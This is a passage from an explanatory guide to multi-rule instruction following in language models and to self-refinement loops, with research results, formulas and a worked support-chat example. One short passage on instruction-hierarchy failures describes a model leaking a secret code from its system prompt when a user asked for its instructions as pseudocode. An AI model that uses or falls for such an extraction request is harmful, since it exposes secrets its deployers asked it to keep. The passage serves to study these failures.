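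Compliance fell much more for some rules than for others. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase and Llama's compliance with a rule to answer in JSON, a data format, each fell by 50 points. Compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell. Mittal attributes the difference to the fact that a ban applies at every word, while a closing phrase requires the model to act hundreds of words after reading the rule. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. The result for word bans is only mildly reassuring for the shop's ban on promising delivery dates, because avoiding a listed word takes little understanding, and a model can promise a date in many ways.

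Some of the failures Mittal calls forgetting may come from ambiguity about which part of the response a rule covers. One prompt asks for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finishes with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it. The checker counted this as a failure because the whole response didn't end with the phrase. A person might well have answered the same way as o4-mini, thinking the rule was about the song.

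Mittal read all 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a format rule that it had followed without that task. Mittal classified 169 of them as cases where the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in another. Some of those models may have lost track of the rule partway through, while others may have interpreted it as covering only the first task. A developer can at least make the rule's scope clear by adding "in the whole reply".

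As a remedy, Mittal put the format rule at the top under a heading that marked it as important, and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance was then between 90 and 100 percent in every condition, often higher than with no added task. But this prompt also left out the original writing task. Instead of writing a song and then a summary under a rule about the song, the model had one task and one rule, which is easier with or without the reminder. Mittal acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the effects of the changes in wording.

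A second experiment gave the closing reminder a fairer test by adding it to prompts that were otherwise built the same way, with one to five rules. It raised all-rules accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of 30, but each condition had only ten prompts, so a 30-point loss is three answers. A closing reminder takes little effort to try, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that a general one will get a model to follow a list of eight rules. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule.

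Rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. In Mittal's tests with a single problem per prompt, adding a format rule lowered accuracy on arithmetic by 3 to 11 points across the three models. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and barely changed on trivia. Mittal's most striking figure, a drop from 93 to 27 percent for o4-mini on arithmetic, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one, so it mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the extra problems.

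Jaroslawicz and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in IFScale by having a model judge how coherent each business report was. Most models' reports remained about equally coherent as the list of required words grew. The reports from o3 and o4-mini became much less coherent, partly because they were short. When o3 had to fit 500 required words into a report of about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one token in three had to be a required word.

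No one yet knows why the task and the rules compete. Mittal suggests that information about the task crowds out information about the rule inside the model, but the study measured only the model's outputs.

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), a paper from the company Yellow.ai, tested 13 models in a situation much closer to the shop's. Each model received 600 business queries, along with passages from a knowledge base and detailed instructions for a role such as product support agent. The instructions covered tone, format, permitted topics and procedures. GPT-5 had the fewest violations, with 660 (1.1 per reply), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330 (2.2 per reply). Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before it answered reduced its violations by 9 percent.

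Models with nearly the same accuracy could differ a lot in compliance. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 87 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 86 percent, but GPT-4.1 mini committed 1,077 violations and GPT-4.1 committed 782. A shop that checked only whether its assistant's answers were correct would have missed this difference.

The violation totals are hard to interpret. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many rules applied to each query, so readers can't convert the totals into per-rule accuracy. Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models under test and came third. They define a correct answer as one that follows all the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a model that was 88 percent correct and averaged more than one violation per reply. They suspect that the long passages distract the models from the instructions, but they didn't test this by varying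 the length of the passages.

### Rules that pull against each other

Two of the shop's rules make each other harder to follow. When Dana asks for her money back, the assistant has to use its one allowed question to ask for her order number. A reply can follow both rules, but an assistant that tends to gather all the facts at once will break the one-question limit.

Mittal tested four pairs of rules that might conflict in this way, comparing each with the average pair. Only one pair, a word limit and an exact number of bullet points, was harder for all three models, and it lowered all-rules accuracy by 15 to 22 points. Avoiding commas while writing bullet points hurt two models and apparently helped the third. The comparison is rough, because a pair of easy rules can beat the average even if the rules interfere with each other.

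A developer can test a suspected conflict more directly with three prompts: one with only the order-number rule, one with only the question limit, and one with both. If the assistant keeps to one question 98 percent of the time with the limit alone but 80 percent of the time with both rules, the order-number rule is making the limit harder to follow. Combining the two rules into one might then help, for example "If the customer mentions a refund, ask for the order number and nothing else".

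Other rules can't both be satisfied. If Dana writes "Promise me the new one will be here by Friday", the assistant has to disobey either her or the shop. Developers usually want the standing instructions in the system prompt to win. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied conflicts of this kind in three reasoning models and sorted the failures by the stage at which they arose:

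- In an identification failure, the model's written reasoning leaves out or misstates the rule that should win.
- In a resolution failure, the reasoning mentions the rules but decides wrongly between them.
- In a realisation failure, the reasoning reaches the right decision and the reply breaks it anyway.

The mix of failures depended on the model and the length of the conversation. On format rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the two instructions were close together. As more harmless exchanges separated them, up to eight, it more often failed to mention the system prompt's rule at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules were mostly in the reply. In one example of a realisation failure, the system prompt contained a secret code and banned the model from revealing it, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.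 The ban appeared in the model's reasoning, but the reply still included the code.

This diagnosis depends on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that produced the answer, and another model did the sorting. Kariyappa and Suh therefore treat the written reasoning as evidence, not a complete record.

One of their simpler experiments shows that a model can break a rule it is able to check. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt in 61.7 percent of cases when there was one exchange in between, and in none when there were eight. Yet Gemma was almost always right when they asked it separately whether the request conflicted with the rule, or whether a reply had broken it. This is encouraging for self-refinement, which relies on a model catching faults in what it has just written.

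Developers can also write rules about other rules, such as "If these conflict, the question limit comes first". Qi and colleagues found such rules in about a quarter of the agent instructions they collected. Some of these rules set priorities, some added detail to another rule, and some required the model to follow only one of several rules. Models did worst on the last kind, so a tie-breaking rule needs testing like any other.

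### What the attention evidence shows

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they write each new token, so a missed rule might seem to result from too little attention to that rule.

*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) offers some evidence for this. Han built about 1,100 conversations in which a later request depends on or conflicts with earlier ones. For example, a user asks the model to keep a health condition private, then later asks for help with an email in which mentioning it would be natural. Models could usually repeat the earlier instructions when asked. GPT-4o reproduced 61 percent of them perfectly, so failures to follow the instructions probably didn't happen because the models had lost the text.

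Han then plotted attention in two conversations where a Llama 3.2 model had failed. In one, little attention went to the request for secrecy. In the other, where the model had to track changing product prices, most of its attention went to the latest message.

Two illustrative examples can't establish an explanation. Han shows no matching attention maps from conversations where the model succeeded, so attention may have looked the same there. The recall figure comes from a different model. Information from an early instruction can also pass through the tokens in between, so the model could use the instruction even if its final tokens attended to it only weakly. A causal claim would require an intervention, such as increasing attention to the secrecy request and checking whether the model then keeps the secret.

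Zeng and colleagues' evidence is more systematic. For 200 prompts in each of three orders, they estimated how much each word of a rule contributed to Llama 3 8B's response. The importance of a rule's token $t_x$ to a response token $t_y$ is the drop in the probability of $t_y$ when $t_x$ is removed from the preceding text $Z_y$:

$$I_{t_x,t_y} = p(t_y \mid Z_y) - p(t_y \mid Z_{y,/t_x})$$

They approximated this with gradients, because recomputing every probability would take too long. The rules had the most influence in the hard-to-easy order, where the model also followed them best. Only two types of rule did not become more important in that order, those on endings and those on postscripts and placeholders, and they were also the only two that the model followed less often.

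The striking match follows partly from how importance is defined. If a response is in French because a rule demands French, removing the rule makes that response much less likely, so the rule scores as important. If the model ignores the rule and writes in English, removing the rule barely changes the response's likelihood. High importance could therefore be a result of compliance as easily as a cause of it. For now, it is a reasonable hypothesis that models miss rules because they don't attend to them, with correlational support from one small model and two illustrated failures.

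### Two ways to get a conditional rule wrong

A model can fail to follow an unconditional rule only by not applying it. With a conditional rule, it can either miss, by not applying the rule when its condition holds, or misfire, by applying it when the condition doesn't hold. For example, the shop's assistant misses the refund rule if it ignores Dana's request for her money back, and misfires if it demands an order number from someone asking about opening hours.

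Conditional rules are common, and models are bad at them. By Qi and colleagues' estimate they make up about 43 percent of the rules in real applications. All 15 models in their test did worse on conditional rules than on plain ones:

| Model | Plain rules kept | Conditional rules kept | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
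| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

To find out why, they took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied, and ran the prompts again. If a model then followed the rule, they attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition. If it still broke the rule, they concluded that it couldn't carry the rule out. By this test, over 30 percent of the failures came from misjudging the condition. The split is approximate, because deleting a condition also makes a rule shorter and more noticeable, which could itself make the rule easier to follow.

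The shop's owner can use the same method on each refund message where the assistant didn't ask for the order number, replacing the rule with "Ask for the order number first" and running the message again. If the assistant now asks, the rule's condition probably needs clearer wording, such as "mentions a refund, wants money back or asks to return an item". If it still doesn't ask, the cause may be the one-question rule or something else in the prompt.

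Qi and colleagues' figures cover only misses, because they exclude rules whose conditions don't hold. Scoring every rule on every turn instead can hide misses. Suppose an assistant must ask for an order number whenever a customer mentions a refund, which happens in 100 of 1,000 turns. One that never asks misses the rule all 100 times but still scores 90 percent, because not asking is correct in the other 900 turns.

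| Assistant | Asks in the 100 refund turns | Asks in the 900 other turns | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Always asks | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Usually judges correctly | 80 | 45 | 93.5% |

The third assistant is far more useful than the first, but its overall score is only 3.5 points higher. If $q$ is the share of turns in which the rule binds, $r$ is the share of those turns in which the assistant applies it, and $f$ is the share of the other turns in which it misfires, then

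$$\text{overall score} = qr + (1-q)(1-f)$$

With $q = 0.1$, a 10-point fall in $r$ lowers the score by only 1 point, while a 10-point rise in $f$ lowers it by 9. The score therefore barely reflects whether the assistant applies the rule when it should.

Scoring only the turns where the rule binds fixes that problem, because the assistant that never asks now scores 0, but it also gives 100 percent to the assistant that asks everybody. A developer should therefore report $r$ and $f$ separately, with the number of turns each is based on. The third assistant applies the rule in 80 percent of the turns where it binds and misfires in 5 percent of the rest. Even at that low misfire rate, 45 of its 125 requests for an order number, or 36 percent, go to customers who never mentioned a refund.

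A random sample of 200 turns would contain only about 20 refund requests, and an 80 percent success rate measured on 20 turns has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the owner should collect refund messages on purpose. The owner also needs a separate set of ordinary messages to measure how often the rule misfires. This set should preferably include some near misses, such as a question about the refund policy from a customer who hasn't bought anything yet.

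### Looking inside the model for the condition

The behavioural evidence suggests that judging whether a condition holds and acting on that judgement are separate steps, since a model can fail at either. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for these two steps inside three small open models, using a kind of intervention that the attention studies did not.

Each model received the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples, and a number to classify. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of values for every token. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the values at one layer from one run (the donor) into the other (the base), and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something in the copied values.

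A simple patch can't tell whether those values represent the condition ("the number is greater than 5") or the answer ("dog"), because the two normally go together. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated them by also using a swapped rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output cat, otherwise output dog". The base prompt used the standard rule and a number above 5, so its answer was "dog". They patched in values from three donors:

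| Donor prompt | Condition | Donor's own answer | Base answer if the layer carries the condition | Base answer if the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, low number | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The two swapped-rule donors give opposite predictions. In the English test of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the output followed the donor's condition in the middle layers. At layers 20 to 22, values from a swapped-rule prompt with a high number never changed the answer, while values from one with a low number changed it at least 97 percent of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the output followed the donor's answer word. The model thus represented whether the condition held before it represented the answer.

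Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this with three models in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the condition test met a separability standard they had set in advance. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the low-number donor changed the answer 57 percent of the time, short of the required 60. They attribute this to their rule for choosing the layer, because a neighbouring layer passes.

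The step that turns the condition into an answer behaved differently. They trained a small set of directions in the model's internal values to switch its answer between "dog" and "cat", and these worked on every held-out example. When the rule's outputs were "fox" and "owl" instead, the same directions worked at most 1.3 percent of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, they worked almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The directions were therefore specific to those two words, not a general mechanism for choosing whichever output a rule prescribes. Such a mechanism might still exist in a form that their methods can't detect.

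This is causal evidence, since changing the internal values changed the answer, but its scope is narrow. The models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the conditions are simple facts about a number or letter, and the answer is usually a single word. Whether "I want this sorted or I'm going to my bank" counts as a refund request is much less clear-cut. Thavarasa and Sukumar also included only combinations in which the model answered at least 85 percent of the prompts correctly, and they discarded items whose donor prompts the model got wrong. The experiment therefore shows how these models apply a simple rule when they succeed, but not which step fails when a large model misses one of eight rules.

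If the result holds for larger models and realistic conditions, a developer with access to a model's internal values could read its judgement before it replies and compare that with what it then does. A shop that uses another company's model usually lacks this access and would have to ask the model whether the condition is met.

### Long prompts, exceptions and chains

Real instructions combine all of these difficulties. The agent prompts that Qi and colleagues collected average 1,723 words, and the best model they tested followed every rule in 27.2 percent of them. When the instructions exceeded 6,000 words, every model's rate of following all the rules was close to zero. Longer prompts also tend to contain more rules and harder tasks, so length itself may not be the cause. Models did much better on rules conveyed by examples of the desired output, often scoring above 80 percent, which is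 a reason to show the assistant a good refund reply as well as describe one.

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tested four newer systems, including Genspark, which scored 0.635, and ChatGPT-Agent, which scored 0.626. Despite its name, it is a different benchmark that tests complete agents on everyday tasks, so its scores don't measure how much models have improved on the older test.

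Conditional rules are even harder to follow when they have exceptions. Suppose a store accepts returns within seven days and excludes opened items, but accepts defective items even if opened. Dana opened her kettle and found it broken, so she should get her money back. An assistant that applies the rule about opened items but misses the exception for defective ones would wrongly refuse her refund.

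In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a policy like this to introduce a benchmark of 96 scenarios. Each scenario requires five rules, which the model has to find in a pool of 200. The researchers took simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books, and made them more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding an exception, a conflicting rule or a requirement that nothing may override. A judge model scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored highest (53.8) when all five rules came from the same kind of document, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest (50.3) when they came from different kinds.

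The 11 models applied rules with exceptions correctly least often, at 34.6 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for rules with conflicts. The comparison is loose because every rule had been through several kinds of change, and Yu and colleagues counted its result under each kind.

Chains of rules made a bigger difference. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four. Each length was tested on different scenarios, so the longer ones may also have been harder for other reasons. Scenarios in which one conclusion fed into several later steps were no harder than others. The difficulty seems to come from carrying a conclusion forward from one rule to the next.

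Models had trouble both finding the rules and applying them. In 72 percent of answers, the model left out at least one of the five rules it needed. Among the answers that cited all five, 66 percent misapplied at least one and 75 percent failed to connect the steps. Giving MiniMax-M2.7 only the five relevant rules raised its score from 25.4 to 40.5, which is still low.

Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores, since these problems take several steps to solve. A support chat that needs instant replies might also run its model with reasoning off. In the shop's refund procedure, too, later steps depend on earlier ones, so an assistant that misjudges the order date can follow the store-credit rule correctly and still give Dana the wrong answer.

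## Building the basic loop: draft, critique, revise, stop

Self-refinement depends on a model noticing broken rules in its own replies, which Gemma could do in Kariyappa and Suh's test. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues published a loop that needs one model and three prompts, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods.

### The algorithm

We write $M$ for the model and $x$ for its input. For the shop, $x$ is the list of eight rules plus the conversation so far. The draft after $t$ revisions is $y_t$, and its critique is $f_t$.

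1. The model writes a first draft from a drafting prompt and the input: $y_0 = M(p_{\text{draft}}, x)$.
2. The same model criticises the latest draft under a second prompt: $f_t = M(p_{\text{critique}}, x, y_t)$.
3. If the critique contains a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit, the program returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft under a third prompt, $y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{revise}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$, and the loop goes back to step 2.

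The refiner receives every earlier draft and critique so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. The critic receives only the latest draft, so it cannot check whether its advice reverses its advice from the previous round.

The developer chooses the stopping signal for each task, such as a score at the end of the critique. Madaan and colleagues generally allowed at most four rounds, though they used three for dialogue and five for making code more readable.

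For most tasks, their prompts also contained worked examples. The critique prompt showed inputs and drafts with good critiques, and the revision prompt added the improved version of each draft. Those critiques were specific, meaning they identified the phrases that needed to change, and actionable, meaning they proposed a concrete change that would probably help. For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, a useful critique points to the loop and recommends the formula $n(n+1)/2$, while "Improve the efficiency of the code" is neither specific nor actionable.

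### One round on Dana's message

Suppose the assistant's first draft to Dana reads:

> Hello Dana, I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. When did you buy it, and what is your order number? As soon as I have those, I'll send a new one, and you'll have it by Friday.

A specific and actionable critique would be:

> Rule 5: "you'll have it by Friday" promises a delivery date. Delete the last sentence. Rule 6: the second sentence asks for two things. Ask only for the order number, as rule 3 requires.

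The refiner then writes:

> Hello Dana, I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. What is your order number, so that I can look into your refund?

The critic finds nothing wrong with this version, and the loop stops after four calls to the model. A program that counts question marks would have missed the double question, because the draft has only one question mark.

The draft also made the mistake of offering a new kettle to a customer who wants her money back. None of the eight rules forbids this, so a critic working strictly from the list wouldn't report it. The revision removed the offer only because it was in the same sentence as the delivery date.

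### What the 2023 experiments found

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the scores without and with the loop for six of them (the seventh was dialogue):

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence with 20 to 30 required words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Make a program faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
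| Make a program more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Invent an acronym for a title | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Solve school mathematics problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The rows use different measures. For sentiment and acronyms, GPT-4 compared the two versions, and each version's score is the share of comparisons it won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

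The required-words task is the closest to following many rules. Madaan and colleagues suggest that self-refinement improved results so much on this task because a first draft has many chances to omit a word, and each omission is easy to fix. The task is probably no longer hard, given how many required words the newest models in Arize's test could fit into a report.

A loop might help only because it produces several versions. Self-Refine tested this by having ChatGPT write four independent answers and comparing the refined answer with all four. People still preferred the refined one.

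In mathematics, ChatGPT's critiques found nothing to fix in 94 percent of cases, although about 25 percent of its answers were wrong. The critiques must therefore have missed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. When the loop used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revising, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1 to 68.9 percent. Some of that gain may come from leaving correct solutions unrevised. Most of the shop's rules are more like the word list than the mathematics, because checking a reply for a second question doesn't require solving a new problem.

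The wording of the critique mattered too. Madaan and colleagues reran three tasks with vague advice in place of specific feedback, and again with no feedback, so that the model just rewrote its draft:

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Invent an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Make a program faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

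Only the sentiment result is convincing by itself. On the task of making programs faster, even ChatGPT's full gain from the loop, from 23.9 to 27.5 percent, was within the margin of error.

Small models of the time couldn't run the loop. Vicuna-13B often failed to produce feedback in the right format, and when asked to revise, it repeated its draft or invented a conversation. When Vicuna wrote the drafts and ChatGPT critiqued and revised them, accuracy on math problems rose from 24.2 to 40.5 percent. ChatGPT alone scored 74.8 percent, so here pairing a weak drafter with a strong refiner was much worse than using the strong model throughout.

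### How the loop does on newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies them all. The models could revise their answers up to four times. In one condition they received no guidance, and in another they learned which items they had failed. Lee and colleagues also showed two models the whole checklist without marking the failures.

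| Model | First answer | No guidance | Whole checklist shown | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The models fixed most of their faults when told what they were, but improved almost nothing when only asked to improve the answer. The shop is closest to the condition with the whole checklist, because its rules are already written down and the critic can go through them. But it shouldn't expect a jump from 30 to 76 percent. The models Lee and colleagues tested wrote their first answers without seeing the checklist, so part of their improvement came from finding out what they were judged on, whereas the shop's assistant has the rules from the start.

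Lee and colleagues also tested feedback that named only half of the checklist items. The models fixed the faults named in the feedback and mostly left the others. A critique should therefore list every broken rule, because the refiner probably won't find the rest.

One possible reason for the small gains without guidance is that reasoning models already check their own work before answering, which leaves an outside loop little to add. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call this internal scaling, meaning that training has taught the model to decide how long to reason. They class Self-Refine as sequential scaling, in which an outside procedure feeds each result into the next step. In Lee and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before its first answer, then used 69.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens in later rounds. In their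 example, it mainly confirmed that its earlier answer was sound.

To find out whether models can act on a perfect critique, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced the critic with a program that reports every remaining fault correctly. They gave 19 models 480 tasks of each of three kinds, with up to eight revisions. The table shows how often some of the models ended with a draft that satisfied every rule:

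| Model | Exact word count, keeping set phrases | Certain words in certain places | Number of sentences, with banned words or length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% |

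With exact feedback, the two best models almost never failed, so in a loop built on either of them, the refiner is no longer the weak point for rules a program can check. The average success rate across all 19 models was only 55.5 percent. These figures include first drafts that passed without revision, but differences in drafting don't explain the gaps. Starting from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact word count in 76.2 percent of cases, while the larger Qwen3 14B did so in 17.1 percent.

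Some models hardly respond to a correct instruction. When the program told Qwen3 30B-A3B to change the length by anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20, the median change was zero. If the shop runs on a small model, the owner should test the refiner separately by giving it 70-word drafts and asking it to cut them to 60 words.

### One critique or several

A critique can cover one fault at a time or all of them at once. Madaan and colleagues used both approaches. For code readability, they prompted the model to suggest a single improvement without fixing the code yet. For acronyms, they had it score five qualities at once, including ease of pronunciation and familiarity. For sentences with required words, they had it identify any missing words and check whether the sentence made sense.

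That last prompt shows how a combined critique can miss a fault. In one of its worked examples, the required words are "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride". The critique of the first sentence correctly lists "animal" as missing. The final version, "The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it", still lacks the word, yet the example critique reports that nothing is missing, an error a text search would have caught. The model was therefore learning from a critique that overlooks a broken rule.

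To keep the number of model calls low, the shop can start with one critique covering all eight rules, provided that it includes a verdict on each rule by number. Separate critics for separate rules require more calls and make sense mainly for rules that the combined critic often misses.

### When to stop

Later rounds help less than earlier ones. Across the three models Madaan and colleagues tested, the average score for required words rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. The gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, each roughly half the one before. If that pattern continued, all further rounds together would add only about 3 points.

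The right number of rounds also depends on the rule. In Jiang and colleagues' test, models made most of their progress on word placement and sentence structure in the first few rounds, while several were still getting closer to exact word counts near the eighth. A limit of two or three revisions would suit most of the shop's rules. "At most 60 words" is easier to meet than an exact count, because the refiner can cut more than it needs to and still follow the rule.

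Letting the critic end the loop saves calls, but it relies on the critic's judgement. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran Self-Refine on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without early stopping. On HLE-Verified, a set of very hard exam questions, the model answered 48 percent correctly in a single pass, 53 percent when the loop could stop early and 58 percent when it could not. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 83.3, 82.8 and 85.4 percent. Early stopping made almost no difference on visual puzzles.

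RefineBench seems to point the other way, since models that revised for longer tended to score lower. But this compares different models, and weaker models may simply revise more. Qin and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the stopping rule and kept the model the same. However, their questions have a single correct answer, and a critic may find it easier to judge whether a reply follows eight written rules than whether an answer is correct.

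Another option is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that the differences between successive drafts shrink quickly and then level off. It proposes ending the loop once they stay below a small threshold for several rounds. This is a sensible way to save money, but a stable draft may still break the rules. In Jiang and colleagues' test, 55 percent of the failed attempts at an exact word count ended with three identical drafts. The loop should therefore record whether it stopped because the reply passed or because the model was stuck. If the model was stuck, the program can start a fresh draft or pass the conversation to a person.

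Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the decision as a trade-off between quality and cost. Let $x$ be the score of the best draft so far, from 0 to 1, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score, and $c$ the cost of another round. With $k$ rounds completed, the value of being in that position is

$$V_k(x) = \max\{\beta x,\; -c + E[V_{k+1}(x')]\}$$

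The first term is the draft's current value. The second is the expected value of continuing, where $x'$ is the best score after the next round. The loop should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. If only one more round is possible, it should continue only when the expected gain in score, multiplied by $\beta$, exceeds $c$.

Suppose three rounds raise the shop's all-rules accuracy by 11, 6 and 3 points, and each round costs one cent per reply. The first round is worth running if a flawless reply is worth over about 9 cents more than a faulty one. That threshold rises to about 17 cents for the second round and 33 cents for the third. The owner might pay for a third round on refund messages, where a mistake is expensive, but not on questions about opening hours.

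Hammar and colleagues estimated their quantities from 50 programming tasks, with ten rounds for each of three models. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while tokens and cost kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. At March 2026 prices, one round cost about 1 cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, half a cent with GPT Codex Mini 5.1 and a quarter of a cent with Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1. They scored the programs by running them. A team that used its own critic's scores in the formula instead would be less certain of the gain.

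For a support chat, the delay may matter more than the money. A loop with $R$ revisions makes $1 + 2R$ calls, or $2 + 2R$ if the critic also checks the final version. The calls have to run one after another, so at two seconds each, Dana's four-call reply takes eight seconds, and a full four rounds with a final check would take 20. Even a flawless first draft needs a second call for the critic to approve it.

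### Which draft to return, and what the refiner should see

The basic algorithm returns the last draft, which may not be the best one. Madaan and colleagues show this with four successive acronyms for the same title, scored by the critic:

| Round | Acronym | Pronunciation (of 5) | Spelling (of 5) | Relation to title (of 5) | Positive connotation (of 5) | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
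| 1 | USTACCSF | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | TACC-SIM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | TACCSF | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | TACC-SIMF | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 17 |

(The total includes a fifth quality, familiarity.) They explain such swings as one quality improving while another gets worse. The acronyms in this example suggest such a trade-off, but the scores don't quite show it, because pronunciation and spelling rise and fall together and the others stay the same. The third acronym restores an F that the second had dropped, presumably to match the title better, and becomes hard to pronounce. The critic had already given full marks for relation to the title, so that score couldn't rise to reflect any improvement.

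The shop's rules can trade off in the same way. If the critic reports that a 58-word reply doesn't acknowledge the customer's complaint, the refiner may add an apology that takes the reply over the 60-word limit. If the loop stopped there, the final reply would acknowledge the complaint but be too long.

For acronyms, Madaan and colleagues therefore return the draft with the highest total score. For dialogue they do the same but exclude the first draft, so the loop can't return the original even if every revision made it worse. Hammar and colleagues keep the first draft as a candidate and replace the best version only when a new one scores higher, which is safer for the shop. Counting broken rules is a crude score, though, because a reply with 62 words does less harm than one that promises delivery by Friday. The owner could rank drafts first by whether they break a serious rule and then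 by how many rules they break.

It is less clear whether the refiner should see earlier drafts. Madaan and colleagues include them so that the model can learn from its mistakes, but many of Jiang and colleagues' models repeated their mistakes. Between 79 and 90 percent of failed attempts, depending on the kind of rule, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Attempts that had more repetition by the fourth revision were also much less likely to succeed later.

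Jiang and colleagues then took drafts on which two models had become stuck and had the models continue with or without the earlier history, keeping the current draft and feedback the same. Without the history, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B was 49 points more likely. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22 and 8 percent. In other combinations of model and task, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. A developer could reasonably keep the history by default and try removing it when a draft comes back unchanged, though this probably won't fix many replies.

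The history also adds text for the model to read. If the rules and conversation take 800 tokens, and each draft and critique together take 200, the refiner reads 5,200 tokens over four revisions with the full history and 4,000 with only the latest draft. For short replies, this increase is minor.

### Adapting the steps to the task

A developer can let a program search for the steps of the loop instead of fixing them in advance. *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Zhou and Cheng, September 2026) describes a method for this called Workflow-Designing Agents. The method starts with one simple prompt and repeatedly tries one of three changes: rewriting a prompt (Replace), appending another stage (Add), or dividing an overloaded prompt between two consecutive stages (Split).

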